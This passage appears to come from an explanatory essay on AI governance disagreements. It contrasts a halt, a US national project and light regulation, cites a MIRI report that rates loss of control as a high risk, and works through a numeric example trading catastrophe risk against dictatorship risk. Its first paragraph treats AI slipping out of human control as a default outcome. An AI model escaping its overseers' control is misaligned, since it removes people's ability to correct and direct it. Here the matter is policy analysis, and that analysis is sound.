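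Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how hard AI would be to control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt, considers loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. It rates a US national project as a high risk for loss of control, war and harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship, and as a low risk only for misuse. It rates light regulation of private companies as a high risk for both loss of control and misuse. It rates even a halt as a medium risk for lock-in, since a body that can stop AI development worldwide is very powerful. Someone who thought AI would be easy to control would have much less reason to accept that risk.

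Supporters of an American lead and supporters of cooperation disagree about chip controls mainly because they differ on whether China would respond to restraint. Andreessen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree about openness partly because he expects defenders to benefit from AI as much as attackers do.

People can also agree on every fact and still choose differently because they disagree about how bad each outcome is. Suppose a national project would lower the chance of a catastrophe from racing by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 6. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad would support it, but someone who considers the dictatorship twice as bad would oppose it, because the 6 points would count as 12 against a gain of 10. If shared control cut the added risk of dictatorship to 3 points, both would support the project.
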